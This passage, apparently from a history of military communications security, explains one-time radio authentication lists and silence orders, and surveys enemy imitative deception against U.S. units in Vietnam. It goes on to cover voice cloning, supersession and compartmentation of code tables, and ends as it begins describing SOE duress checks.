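Operators use a separate list to authenticate an order that nobody may answer. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Radio Operator's Handbook* (1999) forbids using the ordinary table to read out a challenge and its reply together, such as "Charlie X-ray, India". Since the sender would choose the challenge, an impostor who had overheard one exchange could repeat it for as long as the sheet was in use.

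### Ordering a net to be silent

The list is a sheet of two-letter codes in numbered columns. Each station that may need to send an order or report this way gets its own column, so two stations don't pick the same code. The sender reads out the next unused code in his column just before the word that ends the transmission. Every station on the net then crosses out that code and treats any later use of it as an attempted intrusion.

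An earlier edition of the allied voice radio manual, the Combined Communications-Electronics Board's *Communication Instructions Radiotelephone Procedures* (2000), has a script for imposing silence in an emergency. The control station calls the net, says "silence" three times, gives the time, and says "authentication is" followed by the code. It then repeats the whole message and ends with "out", which means it expects no answer, and no station acknowledges the order. To lift the silence, the control station says "silence lifted" and gives the time and a new authentication.

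Repeating the order makes it less likely that a station will miss it. The Board's example net has six stations besides the control station. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of missing a single reading, at least one would miss it about a quarter of the time. With two readings, the chance that at least one station would miss both would fall to 1.5 percent if the misses were independent. They may not be, because a station behind a hill will probably miss both readings.

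The Board forbids stations to break electronic silence to challenge a caller who has not given the proper codeword or authentication, so a station may hear a suspicious call that it cannot check. Without this rule, an enemy could get stations to transmit by sending a fake order.

A station with authority to break radio silence uses a code of its own. In one of the Combined Communications-Electronics Board's examples, station A192 sends a sighting report with its authentication, and Z34D acknowledges it. The other stations stay silent, because one station breaking silence does not lift it for the rest.

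### Three stations and a missed message

Suppose the stations are Z34D, A192 and H795, and Z34D's column begins with the invented codes HF, QM, BT and ZK. At 1400 Z34D orders silence with the code "Hotel Foxtrot", and all three stations cross out HF.

An enemy who records the order can play it back later, perhaps to silence the net just when a platoon needs mortar fire. But A192 and H795 have both crossed out HF, so they reject the recording. Hearing HF does not help the enemy predict QM if the codes are random.

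At 1600, Z34D lifts radio silence, using QM to authenticate the order. A192 hears this and crosses out QM, but H795 is in a ravine and misses it. Ten minutes later the enemy calls H795, orders it to move to a road junction, and adds "authentication is Quebec Mike, out". The table shows the next unused code on each station's copy of the list.

| Event | Z34D | A192 | H795 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first order | HF | HF | HF |
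| 1400: Z34D orders silence with HF | QM | QM | QM |
| 1600: Z34D lifts silence with QM, but H795 misses it | BT | BT | QM |
| 1610: the enemy sends H795 a false order with QM | BT | BT | BT |

H795 accepts the false order because QM is the code it expects. It also believes that the silence is still in force, so it will not challenge the caller. A192 would recognize the reused code if it heard the call, but a call from a weak transmitter close to H795 might not reach A192. Once H795 has crossed out QM, the three lists match again, and only the times in the stations' radio logs might reveal the deception.

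If the enemy can jam H795's receiver while listening to Z34D from somewhere else, he can make H795 miss the message and then use the code himself, without waiting for a station to enter a ravine.

If the other stations could answer, the control station could tell that one of them may have missed the order. When a control station orders a change of frequency with transmission authentication, the Combined Communications-Electronics Board has each station check the code and then acknowledge in turn. A missing acknowledgement shows which station may not have heard. The Board also advises the control station to consider a radio check after a period of silence. If Z34D had called H795 immediately after lifting the silence, it might have discovered the problem before the enemy could exploit it.

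H795 also has to decide what to do if it hears the code BT when it expects QM. If it accepts only the next code on its list, a single missed message will make it reject every genuine order that follows. If it accepts any unused code in the column, it can recover from a missed message, but an impostor is more likely to guess a valid code. There are 676 possible pairs of letters, so with 12 different codes left, the chance of a correct guess rises from 1 in 676 to 1 in 56, the same as Boak's figure for TRITON.

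A sensible compromise would be to accept a later code and cross out every code above it as well. On hearing BT, H795 would cross out both QM and BT, so the enemy could no longer use QM. The enemy would have to use a missed code before the next genuine one reached H795. If H795 crossed out only BT, QM would remain usable until the sheet expired.

Codes tied to the time of day, like the "Lima Tango" in the earlier example, expire even if a station misses them. Stations need accurate clocks instead of a record of used codes. However, an enemy who acts quickly can reuse a current code against the whole net unless the stations also cross it out.

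The list also must not repeat any code. The U.S. Marine Corps' classroom sample has six columns of 13 codes, and some codes occur twice in the same column. SD, for instance, is both the first and the eleventh code in column 18. A station that had crossed out the first SD might mistake the second for an intrusion. If it still accepted SD, anyone who had heard the first one could use it. The sample's rows are labeled with even numbers from 0 to 24. These may be hours, in which case the time would distinguish the two SDs.

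### The code does not depend on the order

The false order worked because QM does not depend on the words "silence lifted". QM was printed on the sheet before anyone knew which order it would accompany, and it would authenticate an order to move equally well. H795 can conclude that whoever first sent QM had the list, but not that this person wrote the order it has just heard. The spoken time doesn't help, because the enemy can say a new one.

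A one-time code by itself does not protect the address either, which was one of Boak's concerns. If Z34D sends A192 an order with the code BT and H795 misses it, the enemy can send the same order to H795, and the code will not show that the order was meant for A192. To prevent this, the sender would have to compute the code from the words and address of the message, which a printed list does not allow.

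Codewords are a partial solution. The Combined Communications-Electronics Board defines a codeword as a single word with a meaning agreed in advance, and intends each one to be used once. In one of its examples, TOWER accompanies an order lifting silence on a particular frequency. If stations accept TOWER only for that purpose, an enemy who repeats it to a station that missed it can lift the silence there, but cannot order the station to move. However, someone has to foresee each order and distribute a word for it, whereas a two-letter code works with any order, even an unplanned one.

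The Board also covers silence orders that have to pass from one net to another. Each subordinate control station repeats the order on its own net with a different codeword or its own transmission authentication. This is sensible because stations on the lower net may not have heard the original proof. If they accepted the same one, an enemy listening to the higher net could use it to send them a false order before the genuine one arrived.

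### BAMBOO TREE

Boak describes BAMBOO TREE, a one-time authentication system for pilots. It came as a deck of cards, and the specimen in his lectures has 32 numbered pairs of letters. Each pilot received a small batch of codes for each day's flights, and ground stations controlled who had which batch.

Boak wrote that BAMBOO TREE had "the usual great security and narrow applicability" of one-time systems. Its main difficulty was allocating the codes carefully for every flight. If two pilots received the same batch by mistake, the second to use a code would look like an impostor.

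Pilots could not use the system to check each other. A ground station could compare a pilot's code with its record of the batches, but another pilot had only his own batch. Boak pointed out that a pilot could not carry the whole deck and, even if he did, would not have time to search thousands of cards for one code. Searching 1,000 cards at one card a second would take up to 17 minutes.

A caller could shorten the search by naming his card, but the other pilot would still need a copy of it and would have to know which of its codes the caller had already used. The other pilot might have been out of range when the caller used them with the ground station. To check each other, two pilots would therefore have needed an ordinary challenge-and-reply table, such as TRITON, or help from a ground station in contact with both.

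### Four hundred books for twenty stations

Boak explained the same problem with one-time codes for whole messages. An ordinary code book may list several code groups for a common word such as "artillery", and the sender can choose any of them. If he crosses out each group after using it, the code becomes practically immune to analysis because an eavesdropper never sees a group repeated. Boak then asked why the NSA had not adopted this method everywhere.

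A large code book of the time had about 32 pages. Giving every entry half a dozen groups would expand it to about 200 pages, making it too big for a pocket and awkward to search. Boak considered keeping track of used groups the more serious problem. In a net of 20 stations, no operator knows which groups the others have used unless everyone listens to everyone else all the time, which Boak noted rarely happens.

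One solution is to let only one station send. Its record alone then determines which group comes next. This suits a headquarters that broadcasts orders, but the other stations cannot use the code to reply.

If every station needs to send, each can have its own code. In a net of 20, each operator then needs one book for sending and 19 for receiving, or 400 books in all. A net of 100 needs 10,000. Because *n* stations need *n*² books, adding one station to a net of 20 takes 41 more, 21 for the new station and one for each of the others. Boak also asked his audience to imagine an operator in the field searching through 19 books for the one that matched an incoming message.

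The table compares the number of books for different arrangements. The middle row applies the BAMBOO TREE pattern, assuming each pilot shares one book with a ground station and none with the other pilots.

| Who can send to whom | 20 stations | 100 stations |
|---|---|---|
| One station sends and the others only receive | 20 | 100 |
| A ground station and each pilot send to each other | 38 | 198 |
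| Every station sends to every other | 400 | 10,000 |

Boak put the NSA's output of codes at about 5 million copies a year, most of which lasted only a day. If a net of 100 stations replaced 10,000 books every day, it would use 3.65 million a year, almost three quarters of that output. He concluded that such one-time codes suited very small nets, preferably of two stations.

A list of authentication codes avoids most of this bulk because it needs only two letters for each transmission, instead of a group for every word. One sheet can hold a column for each of 20 senders, so 20 copies are enough for the net. Two-letter codes would be too few for a very large net, since 100 senders with 13 codes each would need 1,300 codes and there are only 676 pairs of letters. Such a net would need longer codes, fewer codes per sender, or a rule allowing the same pair to appear in different senders' columns.

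Putting the columns on one sheet does not make the record easier to keep, because each of the 20 stations still has to follow all 20 columns. Every transmission a station misses leaves a code that an enemy can use against it. If an operator forgets to cross out a code, the station will accept it again, and crossing out the wrong code may lead it to reject a genuine order later. If a station loses its sheet and takes a clean copy from the safe, it will accept every code the enemy has recorded since the sheet came into use, unless someone copies the crossings-out onto the new one.

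Challenge and reply does not require a record of used codes, because the challenger asks a new question each time and needs to know only the answer. With a one-time list, stations can be sure their records agree only when they all start a new sheet. Frequent sheet changes therefore help even if the enemy cannot predict an unused code, because they cancel any used codes that a station failed to cross out.

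## Impostors on the radio in Vietnam and since

American operators in Vietnam usually failed to authenticate, and enemy soldiers who had studied their radio nets began calling them with questions and false orders. The Army Security Agency (ASA), which monitored the U.S. Army's own communications for security lapses, knew of 73 attempts at imitative deception against Army units between January 1964 and July 1967. *Working Against the Tide* (Wolfe, Schmidt and Thompson, 1970), a formerly top secret history of this monitoring, reports that 23 of the attempts succeeded at least in part.

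### What the count includes

On six occasions, false calls diverted air or artillery strikes onto friendly positions. Other callers gave false orders to cease fire, and the United States lost at least eight helicopters to deception.

The ASA formed the 509th Group, which compiled the list, only in mid-1966, so the group must have taken the entries for the first two and a half years from older reports. Monitors covered between 2 and 6 percent of American communications at best, so they could have overheard few of the incidents themselves. Most entries presumably began when a unit noticed something wrong and reported it.

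The list therefore leaves out successes that nobody noticed. A pilot who comes under fire over a false landing zone knows something is wrong, but an operator who tells an impostor when the helicopters leave may never learn of his mistake. The recorded success rate is 32 percent. If units noticed, hypothetically, half of the successful attempts and nine-tenths of the failures, the true rate would be about 45 percent. The list could also overcount successes, since a unit that had shelled its own men might have falsely blamed an impostor.

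Most of the incidents date from 1966 and 1967, and Wolfe and colleagues report that attempts increased severalfold in 1968. Part of the earlier rise may be due to closer attention, because the ASA monitored more than four times as many transmissions in 1967 as in 1966. There were also more American troops to deceive.

The Marines, whom the ASA list does not cover, experienced more than 40 attempts in the first four months of 1967, or about ten a month. Even if all 73 Army incidents had occurred in the last 19 months of the list, they would average fewer than four a month. Perhaps the enemy preferred to target Marines, or the Marines counted more generously, but many Army units may not have reported incidents.

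### Two callers who could not authenticate

In 1967, the American headquarters for the war, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), described individual cases in a bulletin for its units, *Counterinsurgency Lessons Learned No. 64*. In one case, an operator with the call sign LITTLE JOE ALFA received a call in English from a station calling itself LIMELIGHT. The caller asked for a radio check, then asked what time the helicopters were leaving in the morning, and the operator answered "0730".

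He then looked at his schedule, found that he had given the wrong time, and called LIMELIGHT to correct it. The real LIMELIGHT replied that it had not transmitted all night. Two days later the false LIMELIGHT called with another question, and this time LITTLE JOE ALFA asked for authentication, which the caller could not give.

The challenge worked, but only luck exposed the first call. If LITTLE JOE ALFA had remembered the departure time correctly, he would have had no reason to call back. The enemy would have had the right time, and probably no one would have recorded the incident.

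The other caller radioed a U.S. Navy ship on coastal patrol. He claimed to be calling from an aircraft with a possible target for the ship's guns, but the crew could make out only the last digits of his call sign, 098. When he asked whether it was a patrol ship, the crew told him to wait, then called him five times to request authentication. He never answered. A real aircraft with a failing radio might also have gone silent, but the crew lost little by holding fire.

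### Orders that nobody challenged

On December 11, 1966, a South Vietnamese patrol received an order by radio to move to a new position. The caller used the proper call signs and seemed to be at the district headquarters. The patrol leader did not ask for authentication, but he was suspicious and sent a runner back to the compound. The runner learned that nobody had given the order. MACV believed that the enemy had planned an ambush.

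A runner can check an order to move, which can usually wait. A runner would have been too slow near Di Linh in February 1967, when an American advisory team under attack called for artillery. Shortly afterward, a second caller claimed to be from the same team and asked the artillery to shift its fire to new coordinates. The man who had made the genuine request was wounded and could no longer use his radio. The team's senior adviser happened to overhear the second call, checked the coordinates, and found they were his own position. He reported the fraud and asked the artillery to keep firing at the original target.

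Nobody had used authentication or a code. The team was saved because stations on a net can hear one another, so a unit may hear someone impersonating it. This is poor protection for a unit whose radio has failed or whose operator is busy.

A third case took place on January 8, 1967, at Camp Holloway, an American base at Pleiku. The command post's switchboard received a request for illumination over "concentration 35", a target the artillery had numbered in advance. A patrol was nearby, so the base provided the light. A request for high explosive on "concentration 1" followed. Under the alternate defense plan, this was the same place as concentration 35, and the patrol was inside the target area.

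The base could not authenticate the second request or ask a question, presumably because the caller stopped transmitting. The base contacted the patrol, which had not asked for high explosive. A caller who stops transmitting can defeat a rule to challenge suspicious requests, but not a rule to fire only after someone has confirmed the request.

### The false order to stop

On March 26, 1967, a convoy in Ninh Thuan asked for an airstrike on a suspected enemy position. A man broke into the radio net, identified himself as the local district chief, and warned that friendly troops were in the area. The strike was called off, and the enemy ambushed the convoy. The real district chief had sent no warning, and nobody had challenged the impostor.

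A warning like this is hard to ignore even when it sounds doubtful. Suppose an officer thinks there is only a one in five chance that it is true, but that bombing friendly troops would be ten times as bad as leaving an enemy position alone. If leaving an enemy position alone counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm is 2 from bombing and 0.8 from stopping. He should stop, even though he thinks the caller is probably lying. An impostor therefore needs to raise only a little doubt to halt an attack, but usually has to be believed to start one.

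The enemy seems to have used false radio calls to interrupt attacks. During an operation in Binh Dinh in February 1966, mortar crews adjusting fire onto an enemy battalion heard a radio call to cease fire because they were hitting friendly troops. At Tan An in January 1964, aircraft dropped napalm on a landing zone marked with green smoke, and a voice in fluent English immediately reported that the napalm had hit a friendly position. A helicopter that had turned away from the zone went back in and came under automatic weapons fire just before it touched down. The friendly troops were 2,000 meters to the south, beside their own green smoke.

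The best response to an unchecked warning is probably to pause and authenticate immediately. If the pilots over Ninh Thuan had held their bombs while someone challenged the district chief, a genuine warning would still have protected his troops, and a false one would have delayed the strike by perhaps half a minute. Most of the harm came from treating an unchecked warning as final. Pausing still has drawbacks, especially if an enemy under fire uses the time to escape, and an impostor could try to cause pauses repeatedly.

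A failed challenge would not have settled whether the caller was genuine either, because a real South Vietnamese district chief might not have held the table that the Americans were using. The pilots would then have needed someone who could reach the chief's headquarters by other means.

### Familiar voices on the telephone

Several of the best-known deceptions did not involve radio. At Da Nang air base, the Viet Cong killed a guard undetected and used his telephone to announce, in English, that the far end of the base was under attack. Nobody asked the caller to authenticate. When the other guards rushed away, the Viet Cong attacked where they had planned to, met little resistance, and did about $15 million of damage. Calling from a real guard post on a real line may have made the caller more convincing than a stranger on the radio.

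In January 1967 someone telephoned all the guard bunkers at Camp Holloway, speaking excellent English with a slight Spanish accent. He said hot food was on its way and asked how many bunkers there were and how many men were in each. One guard began to answer, but another cut in and told him not to, because if the caller was really Vega, the commander of the relief, he should already know. The caller broke off. Vega had not made the call, though the men in the bunkers thought the voice sounded exactly like his.

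NSA's *History Today* (2014), a short note for the agency's staff, attributes the failure of this ruse to a problem with the communication. MACV's version is more likely to be right, since MACV published it within the year and it names the man the caller imitated. It is also more instructive, because the voice fooled everyone and the guard saw through the ruse by considering whether the real Vega would need to ask.

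A similar call went to a single bunker at the fuel store. The guard answered the first question and became suspicious only when the caller asked about other bunkers. He rang the commander of the relief, who had not called him, and an inspection of the line found a tap.

On two other occasions a caller posed as a sergeant from post headquarters and tried to get the men to turn off the perimeter lights and put one man on top of each bunker. He answered several questions calmly and sensibly, so he was evidently not reading from a script. Both times someone notified the officer of the day, and the real sergeant turned out to have been in the mess hall.

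### The "Australian" in Tay Ninh

The longest well-documented deception took place on January 6, 1968, in northern Tay Ninh Province. A battalion of the U.S. 25th Infantry Division was searching for enemy forces when a stranger entered its command net, using the battalion's own call sign. He said that he belonged to the "Australian 173d Unit", that it was on a separate mission nearby, and that he wanted to establish liaison so the two units would not interfere with each other. He stayed on the net for nearly ten hours.

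The caller's accent seemed Australian and his radio procedure was correct. But he gave his position as "about 23 meters" north of the battalion, so close that the Americans would almost certainly have noticed him. He evaded challenges and did not know the authentication code. When the Americans asked for his exact location and direction of movement, he first said that his maps were different from theirs and later that his unit was lost.

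Lieutenant Colonel John Henchman, the battalion commander, suspected a ruse. He told his radioman to keep the man talking and used other communications to check whether any Australians were in the area. There were none in the province, and no unit called the Australian 173d existed. Henchman then plotted several places from which the man might be transmitting and called in artillery on them.

The stranger's next messages showed that a shell had landed close to him, and he asked the artillery to stop firing on "friendly forces". After a few more rounds he went off the air. When the Americans searched the area, they met some Viet Cong and found empty base camps, but they did not find an Australian.

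Henchman was right not to rely on the failed challenges alone, because a lost Australian unit might well have lacked an American battalion's table, and shelling it would have been a disaster. The deception gained the enemy very little. It kept the command net busy for ten hours, but Henchman ran his operations on other nets. The incident is unusually well recorded because ASA monitors took down the whole exchange, which filled 16 pages, and an American television crew happened to be filming at the command post.

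### Would proper procedure have defeated every attempt?

MACV told its units that good communications security could have defeated every attempt, and that authentication was by far the most effective single measure. The table shows what exposed the callers in ten of the cases above.

| Call | Carried by | Did anyone challenge? | What exposed the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMELIGHT, first night | Radio | No | The operator called the real station to correct himself |
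| LIMELIGHT, two days later | Radio | Yes | He could not authenticate |
| "098" and the patrol ship | Radio | Tried five times | He stopped answering |
| Order to the patrol | Radio | No | A runner asked headquarters |
| Shifted artillery, Di Linh | Radio | No | The intended victim overheard him |
| District chief | Radio | No | Inquiries after the ambush |
| High explosive, Camp Holloway | Switchboard | No opportunity | The patrol denied asking |
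| "Vega" and the bunkers | Telephone | No | A guard doubted the question |
| Attack report, Da Nang | Telephone | No | The real attack |
| "Australian" | Radio | Yes, and he evaded | A check by other communications |

A challenge played a part in only three of the ten cases. More often, someone contacted the supposed sender, or a headquarters that would know, by a route the impostor did not control. People thought these cases worth recording, so they are not a fair sample. An operator who challenged a stranger, got no reply and went back to work may never have written a report.

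MACV's claim is plausible for most of the cases without a challenge. The false adviser at Di Linh and the false district chief would probably have failed if someone had challenged them. But "every attempt" goes too far. If all 73 callers on the ASA's list had each faced one challenge from a fresh DRYAD sheet, with one chance in 25 of guessing the reply, about three would have got through on average, still far fewer than 23. The chance of at least one getting through would have been 95 percent. Any caller with a captured table would have had the correct replies.

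Authentication also would not have prevented the trap at Tan An, because the request to collect the troops was genuine and would have passed any challenge. The enemy heard "green smoke" in plain language and lit green smoke of their own. A code would have helped by hiding the color. MACV's "sound practices" include codes as well as authentication, which makes the claim easier to defend but requires much more of the operators.

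Checking by a second route takes time and depends on reaching someone who knows the answer. The second route may also be insecure. The enemy had tapped at least one line at Camp Holloway, and an inspection of the 25th Infantry Division's telephone lines in October 1967 found signs of tapping. Still, an impostor has a much harder job if he has to control two routes at once, particularly if he cannot predict which one the other side will use.

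### How often operators failed to authenticate

The monitors' findings are damning but hard to turn into a rate. In October 1965, before and during the early part of the Ia Drang campaign, the ASA monitored 10,902 transmissions of the 1st Cavalry Division. Operators had authentication systems but were not using them. They opened contact with other stations without a challenge and accepted plain-language cancellations of reports.

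Over the next four weeks, which included the heaviest fighting, monitors heard 28,023 radiotelephone transmissions and reported the same failure. In one case, a caller asked an operator for the locations of all his units and those of his South Vietnamese counterpart. The operator sent the locations of his command and three subordinate units without challenging the caller, using an unauthorized map code that the ASA broke within 20 minutes. Authentication became more common in a third period, when the ASA collected 35,000 transmissions, but by then the division was out of heavy combat and had more time to authenticate.

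A Navy team that monitored Marine and naval units around Da Nang in 1965 found, among other faults, that the units did not use authentication "at any time". In 1967, the 25th Infantry Division's most frequent dangerous practices were failing to authenticate at all and making long, rambling calls.

The ASA's overall statistics are little help in estimating how often this happened. For 1967 they show about 0.2 "practices dangerous to security" per 1,000 radiotelephone transmissions, or some 1,300 in 6.6 million. If operators usually failed to authenticate, as Wolfe and colleagues say, 1,300 cannot be a count of every failure. Monitors probably reported a general failure once instead of counting each missed challenge. A breakdown of violations for one large command lists 312 uses of unauthorized codes but has no separate category for authentication.

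The impostors' 32 percent success rate in the 73 incidents would mean that operators authenticated about 71 percent of the time, using PELE's guess factor and the formula used earlier to compare it with TRITON. This contradicts everything the monitors heard, probably because many impostors failed for other reasons, such as an odd question, a suspicious guard or a runner, and many successes never reached the list.

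### Why operators and commanders resisted

Maneld's *Remembering the Lessons of the Vietnam War* collects the memories of people who tried to improve security there. Ronald Clark, who monitored American units in 1964 and 1965, recalled that people made excuses, saying they had no time and that authentication was too difficult.

Fred Lothrop, who ran the ASA's monitoring company in Saigon, remembered an authentication system that required helicopter pilots to strap a pad and pencil to one knee. A helicopter pilot needs both hands and both feet to fly and should not be looking down at his leg. Lothrop told his own agency that the system was unworkable. Boak's warning about intricate systems applies especially to someone who would have to let go of the controls to use one. B-52 crews on their way to Vietnam carried TRITON, but a bomber has other crewmen who can look up a reply while the pilot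 flies.

Commanders objected instead that security rules could get people killed. Colonel Tom Nicholson, the 1st Cavalry Division's signal officer, gave the example of DUSTOFF, the call sign for medical evacuation helicopters. In some areas a soldier could summon one by calling "DUSTOFF" on a frequency everybody knew. Nicholson accepted that the enemy might be listening, but said the fixed call sign had saved many lives. Helicopter crews also supported units of several nations, hundreds of miles apart, within hours, and could not have carried all those units' signal instructions.

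This is a strong argument for keeping the call sign fixed, like an emergency telephone number, but a weaker one for landing wherever a caller says to land. On January 5, 1964, a caller with the right call sign guided a helicopter into a landing zone where it took 25 hits before it got away. Nobody had authenticated the caller. A crew could keep the fixed call sign and still ask the caller's headquarters whether it had men at that spot. Whether this check would save more lives than would be lost in the extra minutes it took depends on how many calls were false, which Nicholson did not estimate.

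His division changed all its call signs, but changed them back because the confusion hampered operations. He thought changing them was pointless anyway, because there were too few frequencies to change those as well. The ASA's research partly supports him. When three divisions tried different ways of assigning call words, analysts reconstructed the nets of all three within three days. Lothrop, who signed the report, concluded that no clever scheme of call words would keep an intruder out, and recommended changing call words and frequencies together, daily if possible.

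Major General Harry Kinnard, who commanded the division, argued that his troops moved too fast for the enemy to use what it overheard. Colonel Sidney Berry, a brigade commander in the 1st Infantry Division, said that frequent call sign changes confused friends more than enemies, according to HistoryNet.

A test in 1967 suggests that Kinnard was too confident. An American brigade commander ordered three companies by radio to stay in the field overnight, but secretly told them to ignore the order and return to their battalion's base. The Viet Cong attacked the base that night, apparently expecting it to be weakly defended, and met all three companies. The enemy seems to have heard the message and acted on it within hours, though a single attack could be a coincidence.

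Limited training made matters worse. David Fiedler writes in HistoryNet that the Army's new radios were so simple that it gave them to infantry and artillery soldiers, who mostly learned to use them on the job. Most communicators also went home after a year, taking what they had learned with them. Fiedler quotes Lieutenant General Charles Myer, a former commander of the Army's largest signal unit, who said that after 1969 users more or less knew they needed to authenticate, but that the gap between knowledge and practice was "immense".

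Pressure from commanders could reduce violations. In August 1967 monitors found 22.3 violations of all kinds per 10,000 voice transmissions in the 25th Infantry Division, whose operators had gone back to homemade codes because they found the new official ones too complicated. The division's commander, Major General F. K. Mearns, announced that he would review every violation himself and that offenders could expect punishment. The rate fell to 8.0 in September and 1.3 in December. The division also received a new security pamphlet and, from October, voice encryption equipment, so Mearns's warning does not account for the whole drop.

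Communist forces had similar trouble with their own operators. According to the Center for Military History's *The Electronic Battlefield*, their signal officers treated carelessness as disloyalty, and their Morse operators followed strict procedures. But when voice radio spread through their forces in the late 1960s, operators often neglected the official voice codes or invented their own. If even such strict discipline could not make operators follow the rules, the procedures were probably partly at fault. The Americans did not attempt imitative deception in South Vietnam, so they never tested how well these nets could resist an impostor.

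### From imitated voices to cloned ones

Lothrop thought that communications security had improved since the war because modern equipment encrypts automatically, so nobody has to remember to do it. This holds only when people use that equipment, and Fiedler reports that commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan often let troops fight with unencrypted commercial radios they had bought themselves. Those troops were in much the same position as an infantry company in 1967.

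MACV believed that the enemy in Vietnam spent many hours studying particular people's voices. Software can now copy a person's voice from recordings, which anyone listening to an unencrypted net can make, so an impostor there no longer has to be a good mimic. Software could also help with a shortage of English speakers, which often held the enemy back in Vietnam. One operator with translation and voice software could, in principle, pose as many people.

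Voice cloning doesn't defeat an authentication table, since a perfect copy of Vega's voice doesn't help anyone find the letter below X in row C. Cloning threatens the informal checks that people use in place of a table. The Army's rule for canceling a message, for example, accepts recognition in place of authentication. That exception assumes that recognizing a voice is good evidence of who is speaking, which was already doubtful at Camp Holloway, where men who knew Vega could not tell the difference.

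Other features of a transmission can be harder to fake than the voice. In July 1965 the U.S. Navy tried to mislead the North Vietnamese by having a few operators pose as eight extra warships on a patrol net. The Navy's own monitors used direction finding, precise frequency measurement, and the background noise behind the voices to work out that five of the "ships" were transmitting from a single place. But this took specialists with equipment that a platoon does not carry.

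The guard who doubted "Vega" asked himself whether the real man would need to know how many bunkers there were. This method needs no equipment and would work equally well against a cloned voice, but it catches only impostors who ask for something odd. A caller who already knew the number of bunkers, and simply ordered the men in one of them to come and collect their food, might have succeeded.

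## When the enemy holds the codes

An impostor who holds the current table can answer every challenge correctly because he looks up the reply just as a genuine operator would. Issuing a second challenge or requiring a longer reply will not expose him.

If a unit knows that an authentication table is missing, it can warn the net and switch to another. If nobody notices the loss, the enemy can use the table until its cryptoperiod ends. If the enemy has captured an operator alive, even a new table may not help, because headquarters, unaware of the capture, may send it to the enemy with the operator's other supplies.

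### How long a lost table stays useful

Boak calls the replacement of a code or table "supersession." Frequent replacement limits both what a listener can learn and how long a stolen copy works.

Suppose a patrol loses a table without noticing, and the loss is equally likely at any moment of the cryptoperiod. On average, the table stays useful to the enemy for half the period, which is three hours for a six-hour table and 12 hours for a 24-hour table.

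The enemy also needs time to get the table to someone with a radio who speaks the right language. If this takes two hours, a six-hour table will already have expired one time in three, and a 24-hour table one time in 12. The average useful time falls to about 1.3 hours for the six-hour table and 10 hours for the 24-hour table. The longer table therefore gives the enemy nearly eight times as much useful time, compared with four times if there were no delay.

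These averages assume that the enemy does not time his raids. If he knows that units change tables at 0600, he can raid an outpost at 0605 and have almost the full period to use any table he captures.

### Carrying tomorrow's tables

A patrol leaving for three days has to carry all its tables for that period, either 12 six-hour sheets or three 24-hour sheets. If the patrol destroys each sheet as it expires and loses the whole packet at a random moment, the enemy gains an average of 36 hours of valid tables either way. Changing tables four times as often still hampers an eavesdropper, but it doesn't reduce what the enemy gains by capturing the packet.

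A soldier who carries both the current six-hour sheet and the next one exposes an average of nine hours of codes if the enemy takes them, compared with three for the current sheet alone. Carrying fewer sheets and collecting new ones more often reduces this exposure, but each delivery takes someone's time and gives the enemy another chance to intercept the courier.

Electronic keys raise the same problem. The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020), its doctrine for handling codes and keys, says that some circumstances call for distributing only a limited quantity of future keys. It also tells account managers to destroy old keying material within 12 hours of its replacement, with a witness present. An impostor can't authenticate with an expired table, but an enemy who has recorded numbers enciphered with a DRYAD sheet could still decipher them with that sheet.

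### Reporting a loss and replacing the table

Boak uses the term "emergency supersession" for replacing a code early because someone may have lost a copy. The table below shows how much this helps if the net switches to a safe replacement two hours after the loss. The calculation again assumes that the loss happens at a random moment, and the last row assumes that the patrol started with a week's supply and has been using it up.

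| What the enemy captures | Average useful time if nobody notices | Average useful time if the net switches after two hours |
|---|---|---|
| One six-hour sheet | 3 hours | 1.7 hours |
| One 24-hour sheet | 12 hours | 1.9 hours |
| What remains of a week's supply | 84 hours | 2.0 hours |

Quick reporting matters most when the enemy has captured the whole packet. It shortens the time the enemy can use the codes by more than three days, compared with little more than an hour for a single six-hour sheet.

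The replacement tables have to come from outside the captured packet. If a net loses a week's sheets and responds by moving to tomorrow's sheet early, the enemy has that sheet too. The net needs a reserve edition that patrols do not carry, and someone has to get it to every station.

Under current doctrine, anyone who handles keys or codes must report losses, improper storage, possible tampering and unauthorized access. The U.S. Army warns that undetected or unreported incidents are particularly dangerous because nobody acts to limit the damage. When a key is compromised, the authority that controls it immediately notifies every member of the net and advises the commander, who decides whether to order an emergency replacement.

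It makes sense to let a commander decide whether to replace a lost table. A sheet dropped in a river has probably not reached the enemy, and a hurried change may leave several genuine stations with the wrong table in the middle of an operation. But the commander may hear of a loss late, because a soldier who expects punishment may spend hours looking for his sheet before he tells anyone.

Stations should authenticate an order to change tables, but an enemy who has captured the current tables can authenticate too. If the loss is announced by unencrypted radio, he could cancel the warning or send a false one that leaves half the net on a different edition. The warning must therefore be authenticated with something that was not in the captured packet, such as a codeword from a separate list, or be sent by messenger or over an encrypted channel.

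### Giving different tables to different groups

Compartmentation means giving different tables to different groups, so that losing one table exposes only the group that uses it. In Boak's example, an Army artillery unit in the Pacific and a similar one in Europe might use the same vocabulary and procedures but different code values. Losing a code in the Pacific would then not endanger messages in Europe.

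When more stations share a table, a copy is more likely to be lost, and each loss exposes more stations. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 stations share one table and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its copy on a given day. At least one copy will go missing on about 63 percent of days, exposing all 1,000 stations each time. If the stations are instead split into 50 groups of 20, each with its own table, any one group will lose a copy on about 2 percent of days. The average number of stations exposed per day falls from 632 to about 20.

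The number of printed copies stays the same, but someone has to prepare 50 different tables each day and send each to the right group. Stations in different groups also can no longer check each other, which matters when a helicopter or a neighboring battalion arrives unexpectedly. Boak says the number of people who held a code generally depended on the need to communicate, although the NSA sometimes set a limit when its analysts found that too many holders would make the code worth an enemy's effort to break. Some codes had to go to users all over the world. Current doctrine similarly calls for planners to make each encrypted net as small as the mission allows.

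Boak thought that supersession and compartmentation made talk of "breaking the U.S. code" nonsense, since there were thousands of separate codes that kept changing. He thought only an undiscovered penetration could come close to such a catastrophe.

### A signal for captured operators

A captured operator can reveal much that is not on the printed sheet, including any private rule for finding replies and the way his unit usually talks. He can also speak on the radio in his own voice. If his captors have his table, he cannot warn his side by giving a wrong reply to a challenge, because they can check his reply against the table.

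A captured operator needs a duress signal, a prearranged sign that he is acting under enemy control. He must memorize it without writing it down, and it must look like ordinary traffic to a captor standing beside him. The signal can be something he adds or something he leaves out.

Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), which organized sabotage in occupied Europe during the Second World War, gave its radio operators signals of this kind, called security checks. According to *Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen* (Becker and Becker, 2024), each agent had a "bluff" check, which he could reveal under interrogation, and a "true" check, which he was never to reveal. His captors would make sure that his messages included the bluff check, but London would know from the missing true check that he was a prisoner.

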